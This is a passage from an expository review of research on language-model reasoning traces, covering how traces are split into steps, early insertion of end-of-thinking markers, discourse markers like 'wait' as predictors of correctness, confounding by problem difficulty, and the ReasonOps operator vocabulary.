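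They checked this parser on 545 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which it had split into an average of 62.1 segments each. Of these segments, 91.5% matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, 8.4% were undersplit (they should have been divided further) and fewer than 0.1% were oversplit. An average trace has about five undersplit segments, so GPT-5 Mini's segmentation would have at least 67 steps where the parser's has 62. The errors also cluster, with the parser getting more than a tenth of the segments wrong in 13.3% of traces.

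The 91.5% agreement is high, but the model used for comparison had helped choose the markers. The agreement doesn't show that either segmentation matches the steps a human reader would see, let alone steps in the computation. Banfi and colleagues describe the task as underdetermined, because adjacent sentences can be separate steps or fragments of one calculation. They also tried several methods that group sentences by meaning, but none gave boundaries stable enough to use, and the groups often followed sentence length and recurring discourse markers more than the content of the reasoning.

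### The same passage under five rules

A short invented passage shows how much depends on the rule. The problem is to find the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶.

> The last digit of the powers of 7 repeats with period 4: 7, 9, 3, 1.
>
> Since 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ is 9. Wait, let me check the remainder. 4 × 506 = 2024, so it is 2.
>
> So the answer is 9.

| Rule for splitting | Steps | Steps that open with "Wait" |
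|---|---|---|
| At blank lines | 3 | 0% |
| At the ends of sentences | 5 | 20% |
| At "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" | 2 | 50% |
| At "Wait" and "so", in capitals or not | 4 | 25% |
| The same, merging fragments under 100 characters | 2 | 50% |

The text is identical in every row, but the number of steps ranges from two to five, and the share of steps that open with "Wait" ranges from none to half. If the model had put a blank line before "Wait", the same words would give four steps in the first row, with 25% of them opening with "Wait".

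Segmentation can therefore confound comparisons of models, or versions of one model, by their steps. A model that writes shorter paragraphs will seem to take more steps and do less in each. Transition tables have the same problem. Chang and colleagues split at blank lines and found that verification followed verification 44% of the time. A check spread over three paragraphs adds two verification-to-verification transitions to such a table, while the same check written as one paragraph adds none. A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis with a second way of splitting and see whether the result holds.

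### Signs that delimiters matter inside the network

The network's activity at a delimiter can still carry information about the trace. Xie and colleagues used a classifier to detect from the activity at the blank line whether a trace had fallen into a loop. For the 7B model at the least random setting, its accuracy was 90–94%, depending on the benchmark. They call the model "self-aware" of its repetition, but the result doesn't support that claim. As with other probes, the network may not use the information the classifier detects, and other tokens may carry it too.

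Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, provide evidence about whether models use delimiters, but only for delimiters that the researchers added themselves. They fine-tuned the base model Llama3-8B on text with a new, otherwise meaningless token at the end of every sentence. They then looked at attention, the weights, adding up to 1, that the network assigns to earlier tokens. The new token received much more attention than the average token, and clearly more than full stops and newlines.

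The accuracy results suggest that the fine-tuned model had come to rely on the delimiters, which high attention alone doesn't show. It solved 74.9% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with the delimiters in its input and 71.4% without them. A model fine-tuned the same way on text without delimiters solved 72.5%.

Placement also mattered. In a separate experiment without fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt showed the model where to put the delimiters. Putting them at the ends of sentences raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 73.9% to 81.7%. Putting the same number in random positions helped only a little, and putting one every four or eight tokens lowered accuracy. The best fixed interval was 32 to 64 tokens, close to the usual length of a sentence.

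A delimiter can thus acquire a function through training or examples. The blank line could have acquired one in the same way, but these experiments are weak evidence that it did. Newlines got less attention than the new token and gave inconsistent results as delimiters in the prompt. *Think in Sentences* suggests this is because natural punctuation has too many other uses to be a clear signal.

### When an inserted end-of-thinking marker fails

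The end-of-thinking marker should be the clearest delimiter, since its only function is to end the reasoning and developers train the model to use it. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software inserts the marker early to save time. They used two existing methods to decide when to insert it. DEER has the model give a trial answer when it writes "Wait" and inserts the marker if the model is confident enough. DynaSoR has the model give trial answers at regular intervals and inserts the marker once they agree.

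In many cases the model kept reasoning in what should have been its answer, then wrote a second end-of-thinking marker. With DEER, this happened in 33.9% of cases for QwQ-32B and 16.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaged over five benchmarks, but in only 1–2% of cases for two other models. It never happened when the models finished reasoning and wrote the marker themselves.

The text before the second marker looks like the reasoning that the software had cut off. For the DeepSeek 14B model, it typically contained several "Wait"s, while the text after the marker typically contained none. The text before the marker also tended to be longer when the early stop had removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67). On MATH problems, second markers were rare when the stop removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine tenths.

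Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens paid too little attention to the inserted marker. To test this, they added a constant α to the marker's attention score, for every token of the answer and in every part of the network that computes attention. If the marker's original weight is w, its new weight is

w′ = w·e^α / (1 − w + w·e^α)

With α = 2, the setting for most of the models, a weight of 1% becomes 7%. With α = 4, the setting for the DeepSeek 14B model, it becomes 36%. Each pair of answers, one with this change and one without, starts from the same shortened trace, so differences in the reasoning before the stop can't explain the results.

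| Model | Method | Second marker, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | DEER | 2.2% → 0.1% | 42.5% → 48.0% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5% → 0.0% | 43.2% → 49.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B | DEER | 16.3% → 3.8% | 73.3% → 75.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B | DynaSoR | 28.4% → 13.0% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.4% → 0.2% | 82.9% → 82.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.9% → 1.5% | 73.3% → 74.5% |
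| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% → 28.0% | 83.2% → 81.1% |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8% → 14.8% | 84.2% → 80.3% |

For the DeepSeek 14B model with DEER, the change also cut the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. The effect depended on which token got the extra attention. Boosting attention to the start-of-thinking marker, or to a token ten places before the end marker, produced no clear reduction, and boosting attention to the token just before the end marker made second markers more common. This is good evidence that attention to the end marker affects whether the model moves on to its answer.

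Attention is only part of the explanation. Reducing it with α = −4 made the DeepSeek 14B model's answers longer, as expected, but second markers became slightly less common (13.3%). QwQ-32B responded weakly to the extra attention, and it wrote a further end marker in 60.3% of cases even when the software skipped the reasoning. Koh and colleagues attribute this to a pattern the model learned in training.

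The continued reasoning was often useful. Among the 99 MATH traces in which the DeepSeek 14B model had written a second marker, extra attention to the first one lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Stopping early removed work that the model still needed and had been doing after the first marker. Banning the second marker lengthened answers to an average of 2,189 tokens and also lowered overall accuracy, from 73.3% to 69.4%.

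### Delimiters that the model writes and delimiters that others insert

If an experimenter inserted the end-of-thinking marker exactly where the model was about to write it, the text and everything that followed would be the same, because a token doesn't record who wrote it. The difference that Koh and colleagues found must therefore come from the text before the marker. When the model ends its own reasoning, it has often just stated a final answer in the required format, but a marker inserted early rarely follows such an answer. An inserted delimiter can therefore lack the preceding text that normally makes it work.

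This also matters for forced answering, which relies on the same insertion. If the model keeps reasoning after the marker, the experimenter may credit the text before the cut with reasoning that came later. Adding a phrase such as "the final answer is", as Scalena and colleagues do, should reduce the problem. In tests by Koh and colleagues on the DeepSeek 14B model, a transition phrase before the inserted marker reduced the rate of second markers to 0.1%, and an answer template right after the marker reduced it to 1.6%. Limiting the answer's length and checking it for further "Wait"s would catch most of the remaining cases.

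Experiments that insert blank lines need similar care, because adding a blank line after a full stop may produce two tokens where the model would nearly always write one. If the model then behaves oddly, the unfamiliar pair of tokens could be the cause. The experimenter should therefore insert the single merged token and compare places where the model was likely to write it with places where it was not.

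## Markers that go with right and wrong answers

Some discourse markers are more common in traces that end in a right answer, and others in traces that end in a wrong one. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this by how likely a model was to start a new paragraph with each word. "Therefore" went with right answers and "Wait" with wrong ones. A pattern like this might help predict whether an answer is right. Other researchers have used similar counts to draw the stronger conclusion that models fail because they drop good ideas too soon.

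### Probabilities after a blank line

Hwang and colleagues used the model's probabilities instead of counting words. For a trace X with n blank lines, the score of a token t is

p_X(t) = (1/n) × Σ p(t, given the trace up to blank line i)

with the sum running over all n blank lines. If a trace has three blank lines, after which the model gives "Wait" probabilities of 60%, 10% and 20%, the score is 30%, whatever the model actually writes next. Dividing by n stops long traces from scoring higher just because they are long, which was a problem with DeepSeek's counts. The researchers then averaged the scores separately over correct and incorrect traces.

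They used 30 questions from AIME 2024, 100 from MATH-500 and 100 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B for short), these tokens differed significantly:

| Token | Incorrect traces | Correct traces | Incorrect ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatively | 9.0% | 3.7% | 2.4 |
| But | 7.2% | 3.7% | 1.9 |
| Wait | 25.8% | 15.4% | 1.7 |
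| So | 10.4% | 11.9% | 0.9 |
| The | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.6 |
| Now | 1.8% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Let | 1.4% | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Therefore | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| I | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.3 |

"Wait" shows the largest difference between correct and incorrect traces, at 10.4 percentage points, partly because it is common. "Therefore" shows a larger relative difference, as it is 2.6 times as likely in correct traces as in incorrect ones, while "Wait" is 1.7 times as likely in incorrect traces.

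The rows also depend on each other, because the probabilities after a blank line add up to 100%. If "Wait" rises from 15.4% to 25.8%, all other tokens together must shrink from 84.6% to 74.2%. If each lost the same proportion, "So" would fall from 11.9% to 10.4%. This matches the table, which therefore shows no separate link between "So" and correctness. "Therefore" would fall only to 3.6%, but its actual figure is 1.6%, so the rise of "Wait" can't fully explain its fall.

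The answer format might explain part of the link between "Therefore" and right answers. When Hwang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence, the prompt required a last line starting with "Therefore, the final answer is". A response that runs out of room never reaches that line and also counts as wrong. If the averages include such lines, "Therefore" partly reflects which responses finished.

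It's also unclear how well the measurement covers paragraph breaks. The formula selects the plain blank-line token, but in the same model, about 40 times as many "Wait"s follow the token that merges a full stop with a blank line. If the software followed the formula literally, the figures cover only a small and perhaps unusual set of breaks. As a check, Hwang and colleagues repeated the analysis after full stops and at all positions, and the same tokens stood out, but much more weakly. In correct traces, the average for "Wait" was 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions.

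### Training recipe and model size

The markers differ between models that share nearly the same starting point. All four models below come from Qwen2.5-32B or its instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Further training | Go with right answers | Go with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1 responses | I, Therefore, The, Let, Now, So | Wait, Alternatively, But |
| s1.1-32B | Fine-tuning on about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces | Therefore, So, First | Alternatively, Wait |
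| s1-32B | Fine-tuning on about 1,000 Gemini traces | The, Conf, Final | Asterisk, Consider |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Therefore, So, Now, Let | Alternatively, The |

"The" goes with right answers in R1-32B and with wrong ones in QwQ-32B. The list for QwQ-32B doesn't include "Wait". "Conf" and "Final" look like fragments of an answer format ("Confidence", "Final answer"), so at least some of these markers have little to do with reasoning.

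Model size made much less difference. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen have almost the same lists, except that the 7B list lacks "So" and includes "Hmm".

Hwang and colleagues conclude that training shapes these signals more than architecture or size does. The evidence that training matters is good, and it fits with what Kou and colleagues found, that descendants of Qwen2.5-32B use "wait" only after training on traces. But every model tested belongs to the Qwen family, so the comparison can't show how much architecture matters. The models of all three sizes were also trained on the same teacher's responses, which makes their similarity less surprising. A forecast that relies on one model's markers may fail on a model with different training.

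### "Wait" before and after the jump in answer probability

R1-32B and s1.1-32B both learned from DeepSeek-R1, but the gap for "Wait" is 10.4 points in R1-32B and only 2.3 in s1.1-32B. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues followed the probability of the correct answer through each trace. They used three responses to each of 30 AIME problems, cut the traces every 10 tokens, and forced an answer at each cut. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the probability of 204, for example, is the probability of a 2, times that of a 0 after the 2, times that of a 4 after the 20.

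In traces that reached the right answer, this probability tended to jump rather than rise gradually, similar to the jump in confidence that Scalena and colleagues used to find where a model commits to an answer. Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" before the largest jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

These labels depend only on position. A "Wait, let me double-check" that comes before the leap counts as a rethink even if it just repeats a calculation. Some uses may fit neither label. In a late version of OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues found "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a value that was already correct.

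The model trained on about 1,000 examples, s1.1-32B, wrote "wait" roughly 1.5 times as often before the leap as R1-32B. Each "wait" from R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. After the leap, the two models wrote "wait" about equally often, but at different distances from the leap. In wrong traces, R1-32B used the word more than s1.1-32B. Hwang and colleagues conclude that s1.1-32B learned to write "wait" from its small dataset but did not learn to use it as effectively as R1-32B.

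Part of the fourfold difference comes from how often each model writes "wait". If a correct trace contains one large rise, and a model writes 1.5 times as many "wait"s before it, a smaller share of those "wait"s will lead to the rise. Adjusting for this leaves a factor of about 2.7. R1-32B may also be better at mathematics, in which case large rises would be more common after its other paragraph openings too. The same measurement after "So" or "Now" would show whether the difference is specific to "wait".

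### A correlation of 0.99 from about five points

Hwang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence by choosing one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They compared the stated confidence with the difference between the total probabilities of the right-answer and wrong-answer tokens. For R1-32B, the correlation was 0.99, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the points, was 1.

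They don't state how many points went into these correlations, but the published figures reveal it. Without ties, the rank correlation of n points is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a point's two ranks. QwQ-32B's value is 0.8286. With six points and Σd² = 6, the formula gives exactly that, and no other number of points up to ten does. R1-32B's correlation of 0.9899 has a reported p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which requires five points. (Four would give a p-value just above 0.01, and six would give one below 0.001.) The same reasoning gives five for s1-32B and five or six for s1.1-32B.

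Each point is therefore probably the average for one confidence class, with some classes empty. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual traces, so the correlation can be near 1 even if the gap is a poor predictor for any one trace. Five points also fall in perfect increasing order by chance 1 time in 120.

Another measure of confidence, the average log probability of the tokens in a trace, gives a more modest result. Its correlation with the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 across the four models. For R1-32B it was 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

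### How difficulty can produce the whole pattern

A token that goes with wrong answers need not cause them and can still be useful to the model, as Hwang and colleagues showed by blocking tokens. Banning the tokens that went with wrong answers lowered R1-32B's average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%, while banning those that went with right answers lowered it only to 80.2%. QwQ-32B showed the same pattern. In s1.1-32B, accuracy rose in both cases, from 70.2% to 71.2% without the wrong-answer tokens and to 74.9% without the right-answer ones.

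This can easily happen when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones right, however often it writes "wait". It writes "wait" a lot on 10 of the easy problems and 90 of the hard ones.

| Problems | "Wait"-heavy traces | Of these, right | Other traces | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
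| 100 easy | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| 100 hard | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 45 (45%) | 100 | 85 (85%) |

In the pooled figures, traces with many uses of "wait" are right 45% of the time and the others 85%, although the word itself has no effect on accuracy. Someone who didn't know which problems were hard could still use this pattern to predict whether an answer was right, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem.

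This explanation could account for the results in *Oops, Wait* because its tables give one figure for three benchmarks of very different difficulty. Models check more on hard problems even when they answer correctly. *TRACES* examined only correct MATH-500 traces and found that the number of checking steps before the ideal stopping point increased with problem difficulty.

### Counting changes of approach

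Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, counted changes of approach instead of single words. They read responses from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and collected expressions that signal a change, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in each response and classify each one as marking a real change or as only a habit of style. They treated the text between two real changes as one "thought".

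On AIME 2024, wrong responses had 418% more switches than right ones but were also 225% longer, so they had only about 1.6 times as many switches per token. Switches also became more common with each difficulty level of MATH-500, so difficulty could explain some of the remaining difference.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra switches occur because the model gives up good approaches too soon, which they call underthinking, or because it doesn't understand the problem and tries one bad approach after another. They showed each thought from a wrong response, together with the correct answer, to two other reasoning models, and counted the thought as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to the answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

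This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a validation test, the judges wrongly accepted 18.2% of incorrect thoughts. If a response contains six thoughts, all of them bad, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.818⁶ = 70%

Wrong responses can contain far more than six thoughts, and the example Wang, Liu and colleagues give has 25. The judges' errors on the same problem are probably not independent, which would lower the figure, but they could still account for much of the 70%.

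Their underthinking score has the same weakness. For each wrong response, the score is the share of tokens that come after the first correct thought. In the printed example, that thought ends at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. If a single thought near the start of a long response is wrongly judged correct, the score will be very high. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on all three benchmarks, but had a higher underthinking score on two of them.

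### A penalty on switch words

If models give up on ideas too soon, discouraging them from switching should help. Wang, Liu and colleagues subtracted 3 from the model's raw score for each switch word, but only during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides each word's odds by about 20, so a probability of 40% drops to about 3%.

| Model and benchmark | Switch words per response | Accuracy |
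|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is better evidence than the counts because the researchers changed the words themselves. But accuracy rose most where the number of switch words fell least. The average distance between switch words also grew by only 12% in that case, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-R1, which gained one point. If less switching caused the improvement, we would expect larger gains where switching fell more.

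A later rerun found smaller gains. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, applied the penalty to four models on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B fell from 62.1% to 58.3%, but a drop of that size could be chance with only eight runs of 30 problems.

Peng and colleagues object that the penalty discourages all switches, including those away from a bad approach. They instead test whether an abandoned thought was worth pursuing. They give the model only the question and that thought, ban words such as "wait" and "but", and let it continue. If it reaches the right answer, they train it to prefer this continuation to the original, in which it switched. This test is stricter than asking a judge because the model has to produce the answer itself, but the model might sometimes have solved the problem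 without the thought.

Training shortened responses by 19–35% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.85 to 4.00 points. The trained models also recovered from a wrong first thought more often than the originals (20.3% against 13.2% for the smallest model), so they hadn't just learned to stick with whatever they started. These results support the view that many switches are unnecessary. It's less clear that removing them raised accuracy, because the training also rewarded correct solutions. For the smallest model, a standard training method using the same data gave the same AIME accuracy (30.8%) while shortening responses by only 5%.

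Models may be misled by the text of a failed attempt even after they have rightly abandoned it, which is a different problem from giving up too soon. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, took wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and had another model mark the failed attempts. They then let the original models continue from the partial trace with a failed attempt either left in or deleted. Deleting it raised the chance of a right answer by 8 to 14 points.

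Some of that gain may come from using only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Cutting such a trace back to an earlier point gives the model another chance to answer correctly, even if the deleted text did no harm. Deleting a successful passage of the same length would be a useful control.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

When the same model attempts the same problem several times, the problem's difficulty can't explain differences between the attempts. Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models and measured the share of each trace spent on review, meaning checking or restating earlier work. They subtracted the question's average from each trace's share, did the same for correctness, and correlated the two results. For most models, traces with more review were still less likely to be correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics.

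Problem difficulty can make the link between checking and wrong answers look much stronger, but it doesn't explain all of it. In the study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, comparing traces on the same problem cut the gap from 18 points to about 8. The link also varies with difficulty. Feng and colleagues found it most consistently on harder mathematics questions, whereas in *ReasonOps* (2026) a related signal predicted correctness on easy problems and disappeared on hard ones.

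Comparisons within a problem can also be confounded. Feng and colleagues sampled at four temperatures, and a higher temperature might cause both more mistakes and more checking. Claude, the exception, was the only model they sampled at a single temperature, though this may be a coincidence. They also had to drop every question a model always got right or always got wrong, so each model's results describe only problems of middling difficulty for that model.

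Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, controlled for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. On visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than correct ones. But each model produced only one trace per puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. A puzzle that happens to be hard for one model could still make that model both hedge and fail. On a relational reasoning task, the clearest signs of failure were repetition and a narrower vocabulary.

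The most direct test of the markers for forecasting is to use them to choose between answers to the same problem. Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each AIME question, discarded the 20% with the lowest gap between right-answer and wrong-answer tokens, and took a majority vote among the rest. Compared with a vote among all 32, this solved two more of the 30 problems for QwQ-32B, one more for s1.1-32B and no more for R1-32B. The markers may carry some information, but these gains are too small to be sure.

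Even a clear difference within one problem wouldn't show that "wait" does harm, because the model may write it in response to a mistake. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times and makes an early mistake in 50 attempts. In 40 of those 50, it writes "wait" and rechecks, and 40% end up right. In the other 10, it continues without "wait", and 20% end up right. Of the 50 attempts without an early mistake, 10 contain "wait", and 90% are right with or without it. Overall, 50% of the attempts with "wait" are right, compared with 76% of those without it, even though attempts with an early mistake are right more often when they contain "wait".

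The attempts with "wait" are then right 25 times out of 50, and those without it 38 times out of 50. "Wait" therefore goes with wrong answers, even though rechecking doubles the chance of success after a slip. To detect that benefit, researchers would have to start from the same partial trace containing a slip and vary only whether the model rechecks.

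## Vocabularies of reasoning moves found by clustering and merging

Most of the studies so far counted words that researchers had chosen in advance, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Two projects instead derive their vocabulary from the traces. *ReasonOps*, by three researchers at Stanford, sorts sentence openings into seven groups, called reasoning operators, and presents these as a vocabulary shared by all the tested models. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) merges frequent phrases into single tokens, then classifies them by the reasoning move they seem to express. Both projects find much the same phrases in models from different companies. The models may reason in similar steps, or they may only write in similar phrases.

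### Seven operators from three-word openings

The Stanford team collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models in six families, including Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The problems came from eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning.

The team then took the first three words of every sentence, ignoring capitals, numbers and punctuation, so "Wait, let me check the remainder" becomes "wait let me". To count as a signal of a reasoning move, an opening had to appear in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and all its words had to be among the 2,000 most common in the collection. The last requirement removes openings such as "the double bond", which is common in chemistry traces. In total, 5,464 openings met all three requirements. A sentence with one of these openings starts a new segment, which runs until the next such sentence.

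A small language model, e5-small, converted each opening into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The team grouped the embeddings with K-means clustering. This method places K centres, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, until the groups stop changing. A language model then named the groups.

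| Operator | Common openings | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Starts a new operation |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Adds a caveat |
| Grounding | "i need to", "the question is" | Refers to given facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "yes" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "so perhaps" | Considers a possibility |
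| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "now we need" | States a necessary condition |

Labelling a new trace takes only a dictionary lookup, because the rest of each segment doesn't affect its label. This can produce wrong labels, as in a trace printed in *ReasonOps*. The model's conclusion, "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2", is labelled as qualifying. The trace's first sentence, "Okay, so I need to solve this equation", is labelled as inferring, although the model has not yet worked anything out.

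### How far the method builds in the result

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, so it can't discover that there are seven. The team tried every number from six to eleven and chose the one at which the groups agreed best with the labels of a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

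| Number of groups | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |

Seven groups scored only slightly higher than nine. In a separate validation with seven groups, the same judge labelled 69.7% of 350 segments correctly. Chance agreement is 1/7, so κ is about 0.65, the same as the score for nine groups in the table. With 350 segments, the standard error of κ is about 0.03. If the original comparison used samples of similar size, another sample could have favoured nine groups.

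Two other judges, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better in the validation, scoring 71.7% and 76.0% where chance is 14.3%. But the judges saw the twelve most common openings of each group, and the segments they labelled start with the same kind of opening, so they could have matched the first few words without considering what the segment did. A stricter test would delete the opening from each segment and check whether judges could still name the operator.

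The groups also partly reflect the embedding, which puts "wait no" close to "wait let me" because the phrases have similar meanings in ordinary English, even if a model uses them differently. If grouping openings by what comes before and after them in traces produced similar groups, that would be better evidence that the phrases in a group play the same role. Running the original method on human writing, such as forum posts about mathematics, would help show whether the seven groups are specific to reasoning models or are features of English argument.

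*ReasonOps* emphasises that all seven operators occur in every model and on every benchmark. This isn't surprising, since the second filter removed openings found on only one or two benchmarks. Each operator also covers about 780 openings on average, and would be missing from a model only if the model's traces contained none of them.

How often each model uses each operator is more informative, but some of the differences may be superficial. The phrase "I need to" belongs to the grounding operator, while "we need to" belongs to constraining. The Kimi models use a lot of constraining, and Claude and Grok-3-Mini use a lot of grounding, which could partly reflect whether a model tends to write "we" or "I".

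### Committal and reflective moves

The team calls three operators (qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking) reflective and the other four committal. For each trace, they subtracted the share of reflective segments from the share of committal segments and tested how well the difference predicted a correct answer.

They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct traces have gaps of 60, 40 and 10 points, and two incorrect ones have gaps of 30 and 0. The correct trace has the larger gap in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

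| Problems | Gap in correct traces | Gap in incorrect traces | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (more than two thirds of models succeed) | 44.2 points | 7.5 points | 0.76 |
| Hard (fewer than one third succeed) | 30.4 points | 34.9 points | 0.48 |

The gap predicts correctness fairly well on easy problems but not at all on hard ones. *ReasonOps* claims in its abstract that reflective operators harm performance on easy problems and are more helpful on hard ones. These are causal claims, but the team didn't test them by adding or removing reflection, and models may reflect more when they are struggling.

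The easy and hard problems may also be of different types. Only 33.5% of traces on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench were correct, compared with about three quarters on GPQA and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. The hard group therefore probably contains many more coding problems than the easy group, and the signal could disappear because the type of task changed.

For hard problems, the team also compared hypothesizing with inferring alone. Incorrect traces used relatively more inferring towards the end, with a difference of up to 6.6 points. But this is one of twelve possible pairs of three reflective and four committal operators, and the team examined it after finding nothing in the overall gap, so the result would need to be replicated on new problems.

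### Ranking attempts at the same problem

To remove the effect of difficulty, the team also calculated an AUC for each problem and averaged the results. They trained two predictors. One is a small neural network that reads only the sequence of operator labels. The other uses statistics about the operators together with the words in the phrases.

| Predictor | Six benchmarks | AIME | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
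|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sequence | 0.701 | 0.801 | 0.635 | 0.612 |
| Operators and phrases | 0.701 | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.597 |
| Count of "wait" | 0.600 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.483 |
| Trace length | 0.507 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.407 |
| Model's judgment of its own trace | 0.512 | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.504 |

Counting only the word "wait" gets about halfway from chance to the best overall score. This count does as well as the operators on MMLU-Pro, but the operators add much more on AIME.

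The low scores on MATH-500 may partly reflect grading errors. In the labelled trace quoted above, the model correctly concludes that the integer roots of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0 are 1 and −2, yet the trace counts as incorrect. Perhaps the final answer differed from the trace, or the grader rejected the answer's format. Only 5.4% of MATH-500 traces count as incorrect, so a modest number of grading errors would make up a large part of them.

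A more serious problem is that the attempts at each problem come from 12 different models. Comparing them removes the effect of the problem's difficulty but not differences in the models' ability. Suppose models A and B each attempt a problem ten times. A succeeds nine times and B five times. A predictor that recognises A's style, and ranks every trace from A above every trace from B, has 84 pairs of correct and incorrect traces to order:

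| Correct trace from | Incorrect trace from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 × 5 = 45 | 45 |
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties count half) |
| B | B | 5 × 5 = 25 | 12.5 |
| B | A | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0 |

Its AUC is 62/84, or 0.74, although it uses no information about the quality of any individual trace. The real predictors could learn to do something similar, because the test data has new problems but the same 12 models as the training data.

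The results from partial traces fit this explanation. With only the first tenth of a trace, the operator sequence has an AUC of 0.605, about half of the full trace's advantage over chance. A model's style is visible from the first sentences, while most mistakes probably come later. This isn't conclusive, because a good start could also help a model succeed. The team acknowledges that the operator frequencies partly capture patterns specific to each model. Calculating the AUC across several attempts by one model at one problem would show how well the operators predict success when the model and problem stay the same.

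### How much a backtrack changes

The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each GPQA trace and judge whether the model changed its approach in 1,294 backtracking segments. Claude classified 85.4% as local, meaning that the model rechecked a single fact or calculation. In 12.8%, the model reopened part of the problem, and in 1.6% it changed its overall strategy. For 192 hypothesizing segments, the corresponding figures were 80.2%, 18.2% and 1.6%.

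"Backtracking" is therefore a misleading name for most of these segments if it suggests returning to an earlier point and taking another route. The result also fits the low rate of strategy shifts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found in much smaller models.

Many traces may still contain a strategy change. If each trace has 30 backtracking segments, and each segment independently has a 1.6% chance of changing the strategy, about 38% of traces contain at least one change (1 − 0.984³⁰). A model may also write "wait" several times before it abandons an approach, in which case only the last of these segments would count as a change.

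### Recognising a model from its traces

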